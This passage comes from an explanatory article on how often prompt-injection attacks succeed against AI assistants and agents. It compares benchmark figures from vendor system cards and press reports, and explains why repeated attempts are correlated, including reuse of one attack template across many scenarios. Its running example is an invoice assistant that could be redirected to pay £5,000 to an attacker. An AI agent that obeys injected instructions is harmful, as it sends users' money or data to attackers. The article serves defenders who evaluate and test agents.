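Published results usually rise more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 on another Gray Swan benchmark, whose attacks are much stronger than the competition's average. VentureBeat gives figures for a screen-based agent running on Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes two newer sets from the system card for Opus 5, the safety report that accompanied the model in July 2026.

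| Model | One attempt | More attempts, measured | More attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

If attempts against Opus 4.6 had been independent, the attacker would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

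The gap is probably mainly because some scenarios are harder to break than others. Suppose half of them are impossible to break and each attempt at the others has a 1% chance of success. The average is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts at each scenario the attacker will have broken only about 43% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had a 0.5% chance. The competition shows a similar pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 per scenario. At a uniform 0.5% chance per attempt, they should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some of that difference may be because some scenarios received more attempts than others.

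Attempts are also linked because attackers reuse wordings. If one wording fails, a slight variation will probably fail too. If it works, the attacker and anyone who copies it can use it again. In the competition, one template with only small changes worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company whose staff all use the same assistant could therefore see no successful attacks for months and then many in one day.

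But an attacker who learns why one attempt failed has a better chance with the next, so the sum isn't an upper limit. Outside a test, a company that notices the first few failed attempts can block the sender or fix the vulnerability.

The *k* in the formula is the number of attacks, so reading a thousand ordinary invoices doesn't increase it. But sending another malicious email costs an attacker almost nothing, so a developer protecting payments should assume that *k* can be large.

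### Figures for newer models

The models in the competition date from 2025, and later models do better. The Opus 5 system card compares several of them on a benchmark built from the competition. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
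| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Anthropic ran this comparison and its own models performed best, so an independent repeat would be valuable. A more basic limitation is that, according to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic's version replays a fixed set of attacks from the competition. The 2.0% therefore measures resistance to attacks that already existed, and the organisers had given each developer the attacks on its own models to help it improve those models. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect the same rate from attackers who adapt to Opus 5.

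OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 look very different. In the GPT-Red work, the model resisted every human-written attack that OpenAI reran from a 2025 competition, which Damianakis and Psounis treat as the same benchmark. Part of the difference comes from the units, since 20.0% within 15 attempts is only about 1.5% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The two companies may also have used different selections of attacks or different settings.

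Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's bigger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical screen.

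That weakness fits a wider pattern. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting, but attacks on a screen-based agent using the same model eventually succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For a developer whose assistant clicks through billing pages, the relevant figure is one from a screen-based agent, not the coding result.

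Browser agents have improved a great deal on Anthropic's tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, about 2% of all such situations could still be vulnerable. In August 2026, the month after that result, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers, including Claude in Chrome. Both findings can be true, because a demonstration needs only one working attack, and Zenity may have used a different model or a route that the 129 scenarios didn't cover.

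Companies also differ in how much they publish. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of agent, including some results after as many as 200 attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on connected apps, and Google reported none in its model card. Google has since published results from adaptive tests, including those for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

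None of these figures covers the invoice assistant's own tools, labels or supplier record. A model that resists 98% of attacks may still be unsafe in an application that merges pasted text with the user's request, and a weaker model may be safe enough if it can pay only approved accounts. The developer can use a system card to choose a model, but has to run the test plan on the finished assistant to find out whether an attacker can redirect the £5,000.
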